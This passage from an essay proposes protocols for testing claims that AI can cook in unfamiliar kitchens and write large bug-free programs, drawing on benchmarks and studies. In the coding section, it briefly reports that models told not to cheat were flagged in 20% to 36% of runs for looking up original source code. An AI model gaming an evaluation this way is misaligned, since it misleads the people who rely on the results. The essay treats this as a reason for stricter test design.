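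The sound-only and picture-only scores help explain the result but shouldn't decide it. If the system answers the ten combined questions nearly as well from the sound alone, it may have remembered the plot or guessed from genre conventions. If it does well on everything except those ten, it is probably relying on the dialogue, and the sceptic can say exactly what it failed to follow.

Paying the 16 people who watch or listen to each film costs about $48,000 in total, at five hours each and $25 an hour. Obtaining the films would probably be harder. A studio has good reasons not to give an unreleased film to an AI company, so the system might have to run on computers that the distributor controls. If distributors still refuse, the opponents could use films that go straight to streaming and, with permission, run the test on the day they come out. Critics may have published reviews by then, but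 a model fixed beforehand could not have learned from them.

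## Testing a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen

In 2022 Marcus presented his prediction about a "competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" as an extension of an older, smaller challenge. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had asked inventors for a robot that could enter his home and make him a perfect coffee, according to Assembly Magazine. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, dates a stronger remark to 2007, when Wozniak predicted that robots would "never" manage it.

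In the usual version of the coffee test, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen, works out which tools and ingredients it needs, and makes a cup of coffee. About a year ago, traders on Manifold's *Will a robot be created* gave this a 56% chance of happening before 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus gave the robot cook 26%, even though its deadline was a year later. The coffee test is easier partly because one success could be enough, and partly because houses differ so much. In a house with a capsule machine, the robot mainly has to find a mug and press a button.

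Researchers have already built robots that can do parts of the test. *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (Ackerman, 2013) describes a Stanford robot that went to fetch coffee. According to Evertiq, a Cornell robot made a latte on a machine it had never seen by following written instructions. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robotic arm that searches for a mug in drawers with unfamiliar opening mechanisms, then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle. It can carry on if someone moves the mug. The announcement gives no success rate, and the arm is fixed in place, so it can't enter an unfamiliar house on its own.

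A competent cook needs skills that making coffee hardly tests, such as judging when meat is done and managing three pans at once.

### Knowing how to cook and having the hands for it

A robot may ruin an omelette because it lacks the knowledge to make one, or because it has the knowledge but can't hold the egg. Marcus and Brundage dropped the cook from their bet because of the second possibility. An experiment by the company StellarEdge AI suggests a third possibility, which matters a great deal.

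In its *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), StellarEdge tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tabletop tasks, such as building a tower and hanging up mugs. When the model chose an object and a path, and the simulator moved the object without using the robot's arms, the model succeeded in 76.2% of 210 attempts. When it had to use the arms through the benchmark's standard controls, it succeeded in 22.5% of attempts. With StellarEdge's own control software, Auriga, it succeeded in 59.2%.

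The model and the simulated arms were the same throughout, so better software closed about two thirds of the gap between deciding what to do and doing it. Some of the gain may have come from extra reasoning, because the model ran at medium reasoning effort with the standard controls and at high effort with the better software. Neither the model's knowledge nor the hardware was the main cause of the 22.5% result, though the model still failed almost a quarter of the time when it didn't have to use the arms.

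Some failures are due to hardware. The company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot couldn't turn a shirt the right way out because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that no improvement in the AI would have solved.

To tell these cases apart, testers can have a skilled person drive the same robot by remote control. If the operator can cook the dish, the hardware is good enough, and any failure by the robot on its own comes from the AI and its control software. If the operator fails too, testers can conclude little about the AI. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) includes this check for a set of simulated kitchen tasks. People steered the robot through each of the 50 main test tasks 500 times, so the simulated hardware can do all of them.

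Whether to count hardware failures depends on the claim. Someone who says that robots can work as cooks should count every failure, since the customer goes without dinner whichever part fails. Someone who says only that AI can cook can fairly exclude the dishes that the operator couldn't make either. Excluding failures of the control software as well would leave only a claim about what the AI knows, which could be tested more cheaply by having the AI watch through a camera and tell a person who can't cook what to do. The person would follow each instruction literally, without adding anything of their own.

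Opponents also have to say which combination of models counts as "the AI". Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a separate model trained to move robot arms than when they controlled an arm directly. The pair still did slightly worse than the arm-moving model alone, except on tasks which that model couldn't do by itself.

### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus turned Marcus's phrase into a list of conditions, which Manifold copied for its own market. Most of the conditions are sensible, but they leave important choices to whoever stages the demonstration.

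| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| At least three kitchens not seen in training | Who picks the kitchens |
| At least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook | Whether this means twenty in total or twenty in each kitchen, and whether they must all be different |
| Failures on no more than 1% of dishes | Whether earlier attempts count |
| Up to a week to learn the kitchen | Whether engineers may train the robot there |
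| No more than 130% of a professional cook's time | Whose time, if nobody has measured it |

Under the lower reading of the second condition, a robot could pass by cooking eighteen dishes in one kitchen and one in each of the others. Under the higher reading, it must cook sixty. Neither is enough to show that its failure rate is below 1%. That takes 299 dishes without a failure, and more if dishes cooked in the same kitchen tend to fail together.

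In practice, the 1% limit requires the robot to be perfect on the day, because one spoiled dish in sixty is already a failure rate of 1.7%. But a company with a mediocre robot can get around this by trying again. If a robot fails 10% of the time, it will cook twenty dishes in a row without a failure in 12% of attempts, so the company would need about eight attempts on average to film a perfect run. The conditions don't require it to disclose the failed attempts.

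The week of learning is meant to let the robot find out where things are and how they work, as a new cook would, but it leaves time for much more training than that. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of training data for most of its household tasks. In a week, its engineers could steer the robot through all twenty dishes in the test kitchen and train it on the recordings, and the kitchen would no longer be unfamiliar to the robot.

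The time limit is meant to keep food from arriving cold or stale. If no figures exist for professionals, Metaculus may use the preparation time in a cookbook. Cookbooks usually give times for home cooks, who are slower, so this would make the test easier.

The conditions also set a low standard for the cooking, since a dish counts if it is edible and recognizable. A robot could oversalt the soup, leave the gas on and the pans dirty, and still pass. It never has to replace a missing ingredient. The copied conditions don't rule out a person steering the robot from another room, although the Metaculus administrators, who make the final decision, could refuse to call such a demonstration credible.

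### What real robots have done

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on robots in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI. Their standard for cooking was lower than Marcus's. A robot had to make a simple sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and be able to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. They still put cooking in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage".

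Robots had grilled meat, made an omelette, cooked shrimp and made a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. Zippy, one of the best systems, has arms that cook meat for professional chefs, but people had peeled and cut its ingredients beforehand. It worked at roughly 60% of human speed. Rivière and Denain consider that fast enough, but a cook at that speed takes 167% of a professional's time and would exceed the Metaculus time limit on every dish.

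The most impressive household results came from robots attempting a list of chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson published as a "Humanoid Olympics". Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots spread peanut butter on bread, washed a greasy pan and opened a lock with a key. They completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months, though Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more.

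Their average success rate was 52%. That is remarkable for chores that no robot had done before, but making a meal takes several such chores in a row. If a supper took five of them and each succeeded independently 52% of the time, the robot would finish about 4% of suppers. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again would do better, except when the mistake can't be undone, such as burning the food. Holson, in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, doubted that the skills would work with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

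*ZimaBlue* (2026) measures how much such changes matter. Its robot arm did tasks such as stacking bowls, moving bread, opening an air fryer and pushing down a toaster switch. On these four kinds of task, it succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts under normal laboratory conditions and in 23 of 40 with glare, flashing lights, an unfamiliar tablecloth or extra objects on the table. An unfamiliar home would change all of these things at once, and would also have a different air fryer.

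None of these studies had a robot cook a whole meal in a stranger's kitchen. In Rivière and Denain's review, the best evidence that robots can cope with new homes came from folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, where mistakes usually don't need to be fixed right away.

### Searing meat in a simulator

Simulated kitchens provide far more data than real ones. For RoboCasa365, Nasiriany and colleagues modelled 50 kitchen layouts on real American homes and combined each with 50 sets of appliances and surfaces to make 2,500 kitchens. Ten more kitchens have styles that the robots never see in training. The 50 main test tasks range from closing a fridge to sequences of 15 steps.

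Scores rose quickly in 2026. The best of the four systems in the original study completed 20.0% of attempts, but only 4.4% on combinations of skills missing from its training data. *Axiom-0* (Shu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.1% as the highest published score on the leaderboard on 3 October and reports 62.3% for its own system. The same month, *EmbodiedRSI* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.0% overall and 71.3% on the unfamiliar combinations, after its system ran practice trials in the simulator. In November, Auriga reached 73.2% in the ten new kitchens without practice.

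Averages over 50 tasks hide how hard the tasks closest to cooking are. One leaderboard entry, LY-GWM-RoboCasa, has a full task-by-task breakdown from a neutral party, the benchmark's maintainers, who ran 30 attempts at each task and posted the results on 28 September. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (Ma, Ma and Ma, 2026), the October report on the system, reprints them. LY-GWM-RoboCasa completed 23.6% of all attempts, which put it twelfth of 17 on the leaderboard. *RoboHarness* (2026) gives results by task for another model, RoboCoder-27B, but from only two attempts at each.

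| System | All 50 tasks | Searing meat | Preparing coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LY-GWM-RoboCasa, tested by the maintainers | 23.6% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| *ZimaBlue* | – | 16% | 22% |
| RoboCoder-27B | 46% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Auriga | 73.2% | At least 1 of 5 | At least 1 of 5 |

The last row is inferred from Auriga's list of the four tasks it failed every time, which doesn't include these two. The samples are small. Two successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 22%, so ZimaBlue may be no better than LY-GWM-RoboCasa at searing meat, although it is clearly better at coffee.

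The maintainers' result also illustrates why outsiders should repeat a test. Developers usually have an interest in reporting high scores, but Ma and colleagues had measured their own system at only 8.28%, about a third of what the maintainers found. They don't explain the difference, but they had also tested the public version of another model, GR00T N1.5, and got 8.48%, while the leaderboard has it at 23.9%. Their run used different kitchens, but something in their setup probably made both scores too low.

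Practice on the test tasks themselves makes a large difference. The system in *MOST* (2026), which was trained on them, put a kettle on to boil in 90% of attempts and fetched toast in 87%. LY-GWM-RoboCasa, without that training, managed 23% and 0%. This is another reason to be careful about what a robot's makers are allowed to do during a week in the test kitchen.

The tasks require less than their names suggest. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) lists the instruction for "kettle boiling" as moving the kettle from the counter to a burner and turning the burner on. The robot doesn't have to wait for the water to boil. Similarly, searing meat in the simulator tests whether a robot can handle meat, a pan and a stove, but gives no evidence that it can tell browned meat from burnt meat.

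Agents in the simulator may also have help that would be unavailable in a real kitchen. Auriga had access to the program that decides whether each task has succeeded, with live readings of the conditions it checks. The simulation also paused while the model previewed its movements. In a real kitchen, no program reports when a steak is done, and the steak keeps cooking while the model plans.

### What a demonstration video leaves out

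Most people who have seen a robot cook have seen it in a short video, and even a genuine video can mislead.

Viewers seldom learn how many takes the company discarded. A good clip takes about two attempts at a success rate of 52% and about twenty at 5%, but it looks just as good either way. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing its success rate along with the videos. Editing also hides pauses and rescues, and Rivière and Denain found that companies often speed up their footage, in some cases tenfold. They contrast this with a one-hour uncut recording of a robot sorting parcels, which let viewers see it struggle and recover.

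Remote operation is harder to spot. Rivière and Denain judged that one company's video of a robot watering plants did not appear to show autonomous behaviour. Harvey (2025) reports in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that Physical Intelligence describes all its Olympics videos as autonomous. But many working robots get occasional help, and a customer that uses the company's models to pack orders mentions a "remote intervention team" in a statement published by Physical Intelligence. Such a team is fine in a warehouse, but in a test, a person who takes over for ten seconds to unstick a drawer may have done the only difficult part of the recipe.

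Even an honest, uncut video doesn't show what happened before the camera started. Someone may have cleared the counter, chopped the onions, opened the jars and chosen the one pan that the gripper can hold.

### How people examine cooks

Examiners of human cooks assess several things that the Metaculus conditions leave out. In the American Culinary Federation's practical exams, evaluators watch candidates work and score their hygiene, organization and technique as well as the finished food. Restaurants often ask applicants to work a trial shift, which is even closer to Marcus's claim because the applicant cooks in a kitchen that somebody else arranged.

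A robot test should copy how judges watch the work as well as taste the result, because a salad can taste excellent even if the cook cut it on a board that had held raw chicken. It should also copy the fixed time limit and the common ingredients.

A practical exam designed for human cooks is too short to test a robot. A human candidate may cook only a few dishes, because the examiner can assume that a person who makes a good hollandaise can also find a saucepan, open a stiff jar and notice smoke. The examiner can't assume this of a robot. Written exams are even less suitable. Canada's Red Seal exam for cooks is multiple-choice, which works because candidates have already spent thousands of hours in kitchens. A language model could do well on it, but that wouldn't show that it can crack an egg.

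### A protocol for the kitchen

The test below is for the claim that a robot can cook ordinary dishes in an unfamiliar home as well as a person with a year of paid kitchen work.

1. **Kitchens.** Both sides agree on a region, draw addresses by public lottery and invite households until 24 accept. They publish the number that refused. The only grounds for excluding a kitchen, such as a broken stove, are on a list that they signed before the draw.
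2. **Robot.** The company fixes the software and hardware before the draw. Its staff may carry the robot to the kitchen door, since climbing stairs is not part of the claim.
3. **Learning.** The robot has one day to explore each kitchen. Its makers may not steer it, record demonstrations or train it there. The human cook gets an hour and may ask the householder questions, and so may the robot.
4. **Dishes.** The opponents agree on a general cookbook and number every recipe that has at least three ingredients and takes less than 90 minutes. After the learning day, a lottery picks five for that kitchen. The makers may practise the whole book elsewhere, as any cook might.
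5. **Cooking.** The robot and the human cook make the same five dishes from whole, unprepared ingredients on separate days. A coin toss decides who goes first, and an assistant restores the kitchen in between. The robot may take up to 130% of the time that the human cook took.
6. **Disturbances.** Two of the five dishes come with a surprise from a sealed list. An ingredient is missing, a burner doesn't work, someone moves the colander, or the light over the counter fails. The cook and the robot face the same surprises.
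7. **Tasting.** Five diners eat in another room, without knowing who cooked. Each decides whether the dish would be acceptable from a competent cook, and the majority rules.
8. **Safety.** An examiner watches both cooks with the same list of serious faults, which includes undercooked poultry, raw-meat juices on food that nobody will cook, a flame left burning, a blade moving near a person and an ingredient that a diner has said they can't eat.
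9. **Interventions.** The robot's software runs on computers that an independent party controls. Fixed cameras film everything, and the opponents publish the recordings uncut. If anyone touches, steers or advises the robot during a dish, apart from the householder answering its questions, the dish counts as failed.
10. **Operator control.** In six of the kitchens, chosen by lot, a trained operator later cooks the same five dishes by driving the same robot remotely.

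The robot passes a kitchen if at least four of its five dishes are acceptable and on time and the examiner records no serious fault. The human cooks have to meet the same standard. If they fail more than three of the 24 kitchens, the diners or the recipes were too demanding and the test is void.

The test needs a separate rule for missing ingredients, because a good cook could reasonably respond in more than one way. If a recipe calls for buttermilk and there is none, the robot may use thinned yogurt instead, or tell the householder and ask what to do. It must not leave the ingredient out without saying so. Replacing pine nuts with walnuts is usually fine, but it is a serious fault if a diner has declared a walnut allergy.

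Cleaning up gets a separate score. After each session, the householder compares the kitchen with photographs taken that morning. A robot that leaves a mess could still be a competent cook, since in many restaurants someone else washes the pans, but a family would want to know about the mess.

The robot passes the test if it fails in no more than three kitchens. As with the films, a robot that fails in 30% of kitchens has only about a 4% chance of passing. If mistakes are independent, a cook who makes an acceptable dish 95% of the time would fail in about 2% of kitchens. A robot that spoils one dish in five would fail in 26% of them and pass the whole test about 9% of the time.

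### Size and cost

Each kitchen takes three days, one for learning and two for cooking, so a single robot would need 78 working days including the operator's sessions. These are rough costs for one kitchen:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five diners, 16 hours each at $25 | $2,000 |
| Two examiners, 24 hours each at $50 | $2,400 |
| Human cook, 8 hours at $30 | $240 |
| Payment to the household | $1,000 |
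| Ingredients | $300 |
| Transport and insurance | $2,000 |
| Total | $7,940 |

For 24 kitchens that comes to about $190,000, and the operator's sessions would add roughly $16,000. The company supplies the robot.

The test can stop as soon as the robot fails in a fourth kitchen, because the result can no longer change. On the evidence so far, this would probably happen early. A robot that failed in nine kitchens out of ten would reach its fourth failure after four or five kitchens, at a cost of about $35,000, so a sceptic who is right can prove it cheaply.

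A sceptic who insisted on the 1% failure rate from the Metaculus conditions would need the robot to cook in 299 kitchens without a failure. That would cost $2.4 million at these prices, and the human cooks would almost certainly fail the same test.

No affordable version of the test can show that the robot is safe to leave alone in a house. Even if it starts no fires in any of the 24 kitchens, the upper bound on the share of kitchens where it would start one is 12%. The examiner's list helps because bad habits are much more common than accidents. A robot that leaves a cloth beside a lit burner in five of the 24 kitchens has revealed a danger even if nothing caught fire.

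The operator's results on the 30 dishes help show whether the robot's failures come from its AI or its hardware. Suppose the robot makes 12 of the dishes acceptably by itself and the operator makes 27. Then a believer can blame the hardware for at most a few of the robot's 18 failures. If the operator also makes only 12, the sceptic has shown that this robot can't cook most of the dishes but has learned very little about the AI. Remote control is slow and clumsy, so a person may run out of time on dishes that the hardware could manage. The operator should therefore have no time limit, and the examiners should record which dishes would have been too late.

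## Testing whether a large program is free of bugs

The programming task in the 2024 bet requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert user. Marcus and Brundage kept this wording from 2022. The task is unusually hard to judge because a program can give wrong answers for years before a user notices.

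Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 95% chance of writing a large bug-free program before 2030, according to the list of similar questions beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023). The creator of a market on the same prediction, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called "bug-free" "silly" and "untestable". That market requires only that the code have no more bugs than a human-written version, and traders put the chance at 80%. The creator is right that testing cannot show that a program is free of bugs. A mathematical proof sometimes can, but only if the opponents first agree on what the program is supposed to do.

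### What counts as a bug

A bug is a departure from a specification, which states what the program must do. Suppose a choir treasurer asks for a program that splits the hall rent among the singers who came. If the rent is $100 and three singers came, charging each $33.33 leaves the choir a cent short, while charging each $33.34 collects two cents too many. The program could charge one singer $33.34 and the others $33.33, but then somebody has to pay the extra cent.

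The treasurer's request is too vague to determine which of these answers is right, so there is no fact about whether charging everyone $33.33 is a bug. If the specification requires the shares to add up to the rent exactly and to differ by at most a cent, the first two answers are bugs and the third is correct, whoever pays the extra cent. Charging a singer who stayed at home would be a bug on any reading of the original request.

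The sceptic and the believer have to write the specification before either of them sees the program. Otherwise, whenever the program does something surprising, the sceptic can call it a bug and the believer can say it was intended.

They also have to agree on which bugs matter. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes such a dispute about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Some experts regard every mistranslation as "a ticking bomb", while others doubt that the obscure ones are worth fixing. If "bug-free" is read literally, every bug counts, as it does for the first group, and a single misspelt error message would decide the bet.

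### Lines, users and libraries

The 10,000-line threshold is meant to ensure that the program is large, but line counts are easy to pad. A system can spread one statement over five lines, copy the same function into ten files instead of calling it from each, or add code that never runs. Padding need not be deliberate. SlopCodeBench tests how code deteriorates as a system extends it. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI hosts for the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same success rate at their highest effort settings, but GPT-5.6 Sol's code scored more than twice as high for verbosity.

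A fixed threshold for length can also penalize good work. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models rebuilt existing programs. The versions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of the shorter versions probably lacked features, but a concise program that did everything would also fall below the threshold. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had expected a web browser to take millions of lines, until an engineer with one AI agent built a basic one in 20,000. It is better to have independent engineers estimate how many lines a competent team would need for the project, and apply the threshold to that estimate. The system's own program can then be any length.

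The phrase about users covers both working from a natural-language specification and working with a non-expert. These tasks differ because a specification can run to a hundred pages and settle every rounding rule, while a non-expert may not realize that one is needed. Marcus joined the two with "or", so success at either would refute his prediction, and a believer would naturally choose the first. A sceptic who cares about the second should ask for a separate test of it.

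Marcus also wrote that "gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count". Nearly all software uses libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The creator of the Manifold market didn't know what Marcus meant and decided to allow libraries to the extent that human programmers use them. A more precise rule would allow the programming language's standard library and an agreed list of general-purpose packages, but nothing that already does the program's main job. The choir's program could use a library for reading spreadsheets but not one for splitting bills.

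Cutting off a model's internet access is a safer way to prevent cheating than trying to detect it afterwards. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a majority of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges also disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

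### Why testing cannot show that no bugs remain

A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A large program has far more, since its behaviour may also depend on everything the user did earlier. So testers can try only a tiny sample, and a bug may affect only inputs outside it.

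Random tests can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that this is infeasible when the rate has to be extremely low. Suppose an aircraft's control software may fail at most once in a billion hours. Supporting that with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once cuts this to 340 years. If the software fails and programmers fix it, they have a new program and must restart the test. Butler and Finelli also examine models that predict reliability from the pace at which programmers find and fix faults, and conclude that these would need too much testing as well.

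Most software doesn't have to be that reliable. A treasurer might accept one wrong bill in 1,000, and about 3,000 correct bills from realistic inputs would support that rate. But a bug-free program can't have any failures, so even a bug that appears only when 97 singers share a rent of $12.01 would count.

Even heavily used compilers can contain many bugs. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random valid programs in the language C. Testers translate each program with several compilers and run the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code. In a later forum discussion, *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a member of another testing project listed 1,602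 bugs that the project had reported in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, usually with a computer checking each step. A proof could show that the choir's program produces shares that add up to the rent for any rent and any number of singers. Attempting the proof would also expose a gap in the specification. If nobody comes, there are no shares to add up, so the treasurer has to decide who pays.

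The treasurer forgot to mention that children sing free, so the program would charge them and still be proved correct, because the proof covers only whether the program meets its specification. A proof also depends on an accurate mathematical description of the programming language and the machine, and on a working proof checker. It seldom covers all the code that runs, because the parts that read files or communicate with other programs often remain unproved.

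Csmith provided a good test of how much this matters, because one of the compilers it tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. The researchers found unknown bugs in parts of CompCert that nobody had proved correct. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their result that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler's middle stages, which rearrange and optimize the code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no wrong translations in the version of CompCert then under development.

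Later versions of CompCert had a different kind of bug. According to a reply in the comments under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, support for larger whole numbers added many new cases, and Csmith found several in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. These errors did not contradict the proof, which guarantees that any translation CompCert produces is right but not that it will always produce one.

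So verification worked where the developers had applied it, and the remaining bugs were in the unproved parts or concerned behaviour that the theorem didn't cover. A sceptic examining a verified program should check those two areas first. But a sceptic can't reasonably demand a proof of every program. Johnson and Butler point out in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. An AI system that must supply a proof should therefore be free to choose the program's structure.

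### How far existing evaluations are from the claim

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) divides most tests of AI programmers into four groups: repairs to existing programs, tasks at a command line, very long tasks of mixed types, and whole programs built from scratch. People in this dispute cite the first and last groups most. The scores for the first three tests in the table come from *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026).

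| Test | What the system does | Result | Main difference from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs an existing program | 96.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol | The repairs are short |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes larger changes to an existing program | 79.2%, Claude Opus 5 | About 30% of the tasks are faulty |
| NL2Repo | Writes a Python library from a description | 75.3, Claude Opus 5 | The libraries already exist |
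| Zero2Repo | Writes a program from a description | 15 of 17 programs, GPT-6 Astra | Most of the originals were probably in the training data |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilds a program from a working copy | 0 of 200 programs, nine models in May | The copy shows the right answer for any input |
| MirrorCode | Rebuilds a program without its source code | 2,000 of 2,001 tests on one program, Claude Opus 4.7 | The original may have been in the training data |

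The high scores for repairs are weak evidence about large programs. In the SWE-bench Verified sample that METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined, the human repairs changed about 17 lines on average. Passing the tests also didn't mean that a repair was good enough to use. Four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI repairs, along with human repairs, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had adopted all of them. After allowing for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

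Some of those rejections were for poor style, which is a bug only if the specification covers it, but others were for repairs that didn't fix the problem or that broke other code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models had a chance to respond to the reviewers. The gap between passing tests and writing good code still existed in July 2026, when Snorkel AI published scores for "tasteful" solutions on another benchmark. The three leading models each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks, a little over a third of the total, and only 13 of those tasks were the same for all three.

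The tests themselves can be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject correct code. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 79.2% must have passed nearly a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones, and its code may well contain bugs where the tests were weak.

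*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to the claim. Each system received a plain-language description of a program, a list of the commands and functions the program must offer, and an empty folder. The system had two hours and never saw the tests. A program counted only if it passed every test, and the researchers had checked that the tests rejected versions with deliberately planted defects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 15 of 17 programs in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and on 12 in another scaffold.

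With the better scaffold, one of its two failures passed 505 of 507 tests and the other 308 of 320. Overall, 95 of the 121 failed programs that the researchers could fully test passed at least 90% of the tests. It is fair to call such programs almost finished, but Marcus's prediction allows for that. Seventeen programs are also too few to establish reliability, since two failures in 17 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Several of the programs are small, such as a one-time password generator, and the first 11 came from well-known projects.

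Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* comes closer to the required size. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, which involved an obscure command for editing dates. They would work for nearly every user, but they aren't bug-free.

ProgramBench and MirrorCode use an existing program as the specification. This leaves nothing vague, because any difference in output is a bug. But it also requires a system to reproduce the original's mistakes, so correcting one would lose marks. A version that passes every test may still behave differently on untested inputs, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge of ProgramBench, whose tests ran, on average, about 80% of the lines in a sample of the original programs.

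Programs also have to keep working when they are changed. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra got the core features right at 69% of the stages but met the strictest standard at only 16%. Verified-code benchmarks come closest to testing whether code is bug-free, because they require a proof along with the program, but most of their tasks are single functions rather than programs of 10,000 lines.

### Anthropic's C compiler

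The best-known large program written by AI is a C compiler of 100,000 lines, ten times the size in the claim. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks in early 2026 for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only the standard library of the Rust language. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

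Carlini's compiler is strong evidence that AI can write very large programs that work, but his own list of limitations shows that it wasn't free of bugs. It couldn't build every project he tried, its assembler and linker were "still somewhat buggy", and new features and fixes often broke existing features. It also relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one stage of starting Linux, and this comes close to what Marcus meant by gluing.

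The project also had no non-expert user. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the models. When all 16 got stuck on the same fault in Linux, he wrote a tool that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, to narrow down where the fault lay. A non-expert such as a treasurer could not have written that tool. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but an expert's approval of a design is not a thorough search for bugs. Stronger models have appeared since, and it would be useful to know whether they can remove the faults that Opus 4.6 could not.

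### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Two teams of bug hunters can estimate how many bugs they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 30 bugs, team B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, so it seems to catch 40% of bugs. If its 20 bugs are 40% of the total, the total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

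Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different bugs, so about 12 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the overlap of 12 is partly luck. The usual standard error is about six bugs, so the number remaining could be anything from none to about 23.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that nobody changes the program during the search, that the judges can tell when two reports describe the same bug, and that every bug is equally easy to find. The last assumption is the most dangerous, because some bugs are much harder to find than others. Suppose the program has 225 bugs, 25 easy to find and 200 hard.

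| | Easy bugs (25) | Hard bugs (200) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Finds 80%, or 20 | Finds 5%, or 10 | 30 |
| Team B | Finds 60%, or 15 | Finds 2.5%, or 5 | 20 |
| Both | 12 | 0 (0.25 on average) | 12 |

The teams would report the same figures as before and estimate that 12 bugs remained, when the true number was 187. Working in separate rooms would not prevent this, since both teams would still find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones. Butler and Finelli raise a similar doubt about safety systems that run several separately written versions of a program, because nobody can show that the versions will fail independently.

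The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches the payment code and the other searches the login page, they will find few of the same bugs, even if together they find nearly all the bugs in the program. The same happens if the judges count one bug as two because the teams described it differently.

If neither team finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the method can't support a claim that a program has no bugs. It is better at showing that many bugs remain, since an estimate based on easy bugs is usually too low. If a program appears clean, testers can plant known bugs and count how many the hunters find. If the hunters find eight out of ten, they would still miss a single real bug of similar difficulty about a fifth of the time, but if there were three such bugs, they would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

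### A protocol with two tiers

"Bug-free" can mean two things, and each needs its own test. The protocol below therefore has two tiers, one with the verdict "proved correct against this specification" and the other with the verdict "no serious bug found by paid bug hunters in a set period". The opponents should sign a statement of which verdict their bet is about.

Both tiers use the same projects.

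1. **Projects.** The opponents collect requests from small organizations for programs that don't yet exist, such as a booking system for an island ferry or a stock ledger for a seed bank. Three independent engineers keep those that would take a competent team more than 10,000 lines, not counting libraries, comments or blank lines. A public lottery picks 12.
2. **Specification.** One analyst from each side interviews the client, and together they write a full specification in plain language. In six projects, chosen by lot, the builders never see it. They get a one-page request and may question the client, who can't program and who answers from the full version. The judges apply all of it, because finding out what a client needs is part of the job.
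3. **Gaps.** Where the specification doesn't cover something, a behaviour is a bug only if all three judges think that no competent programmer could have considered it acceptable.
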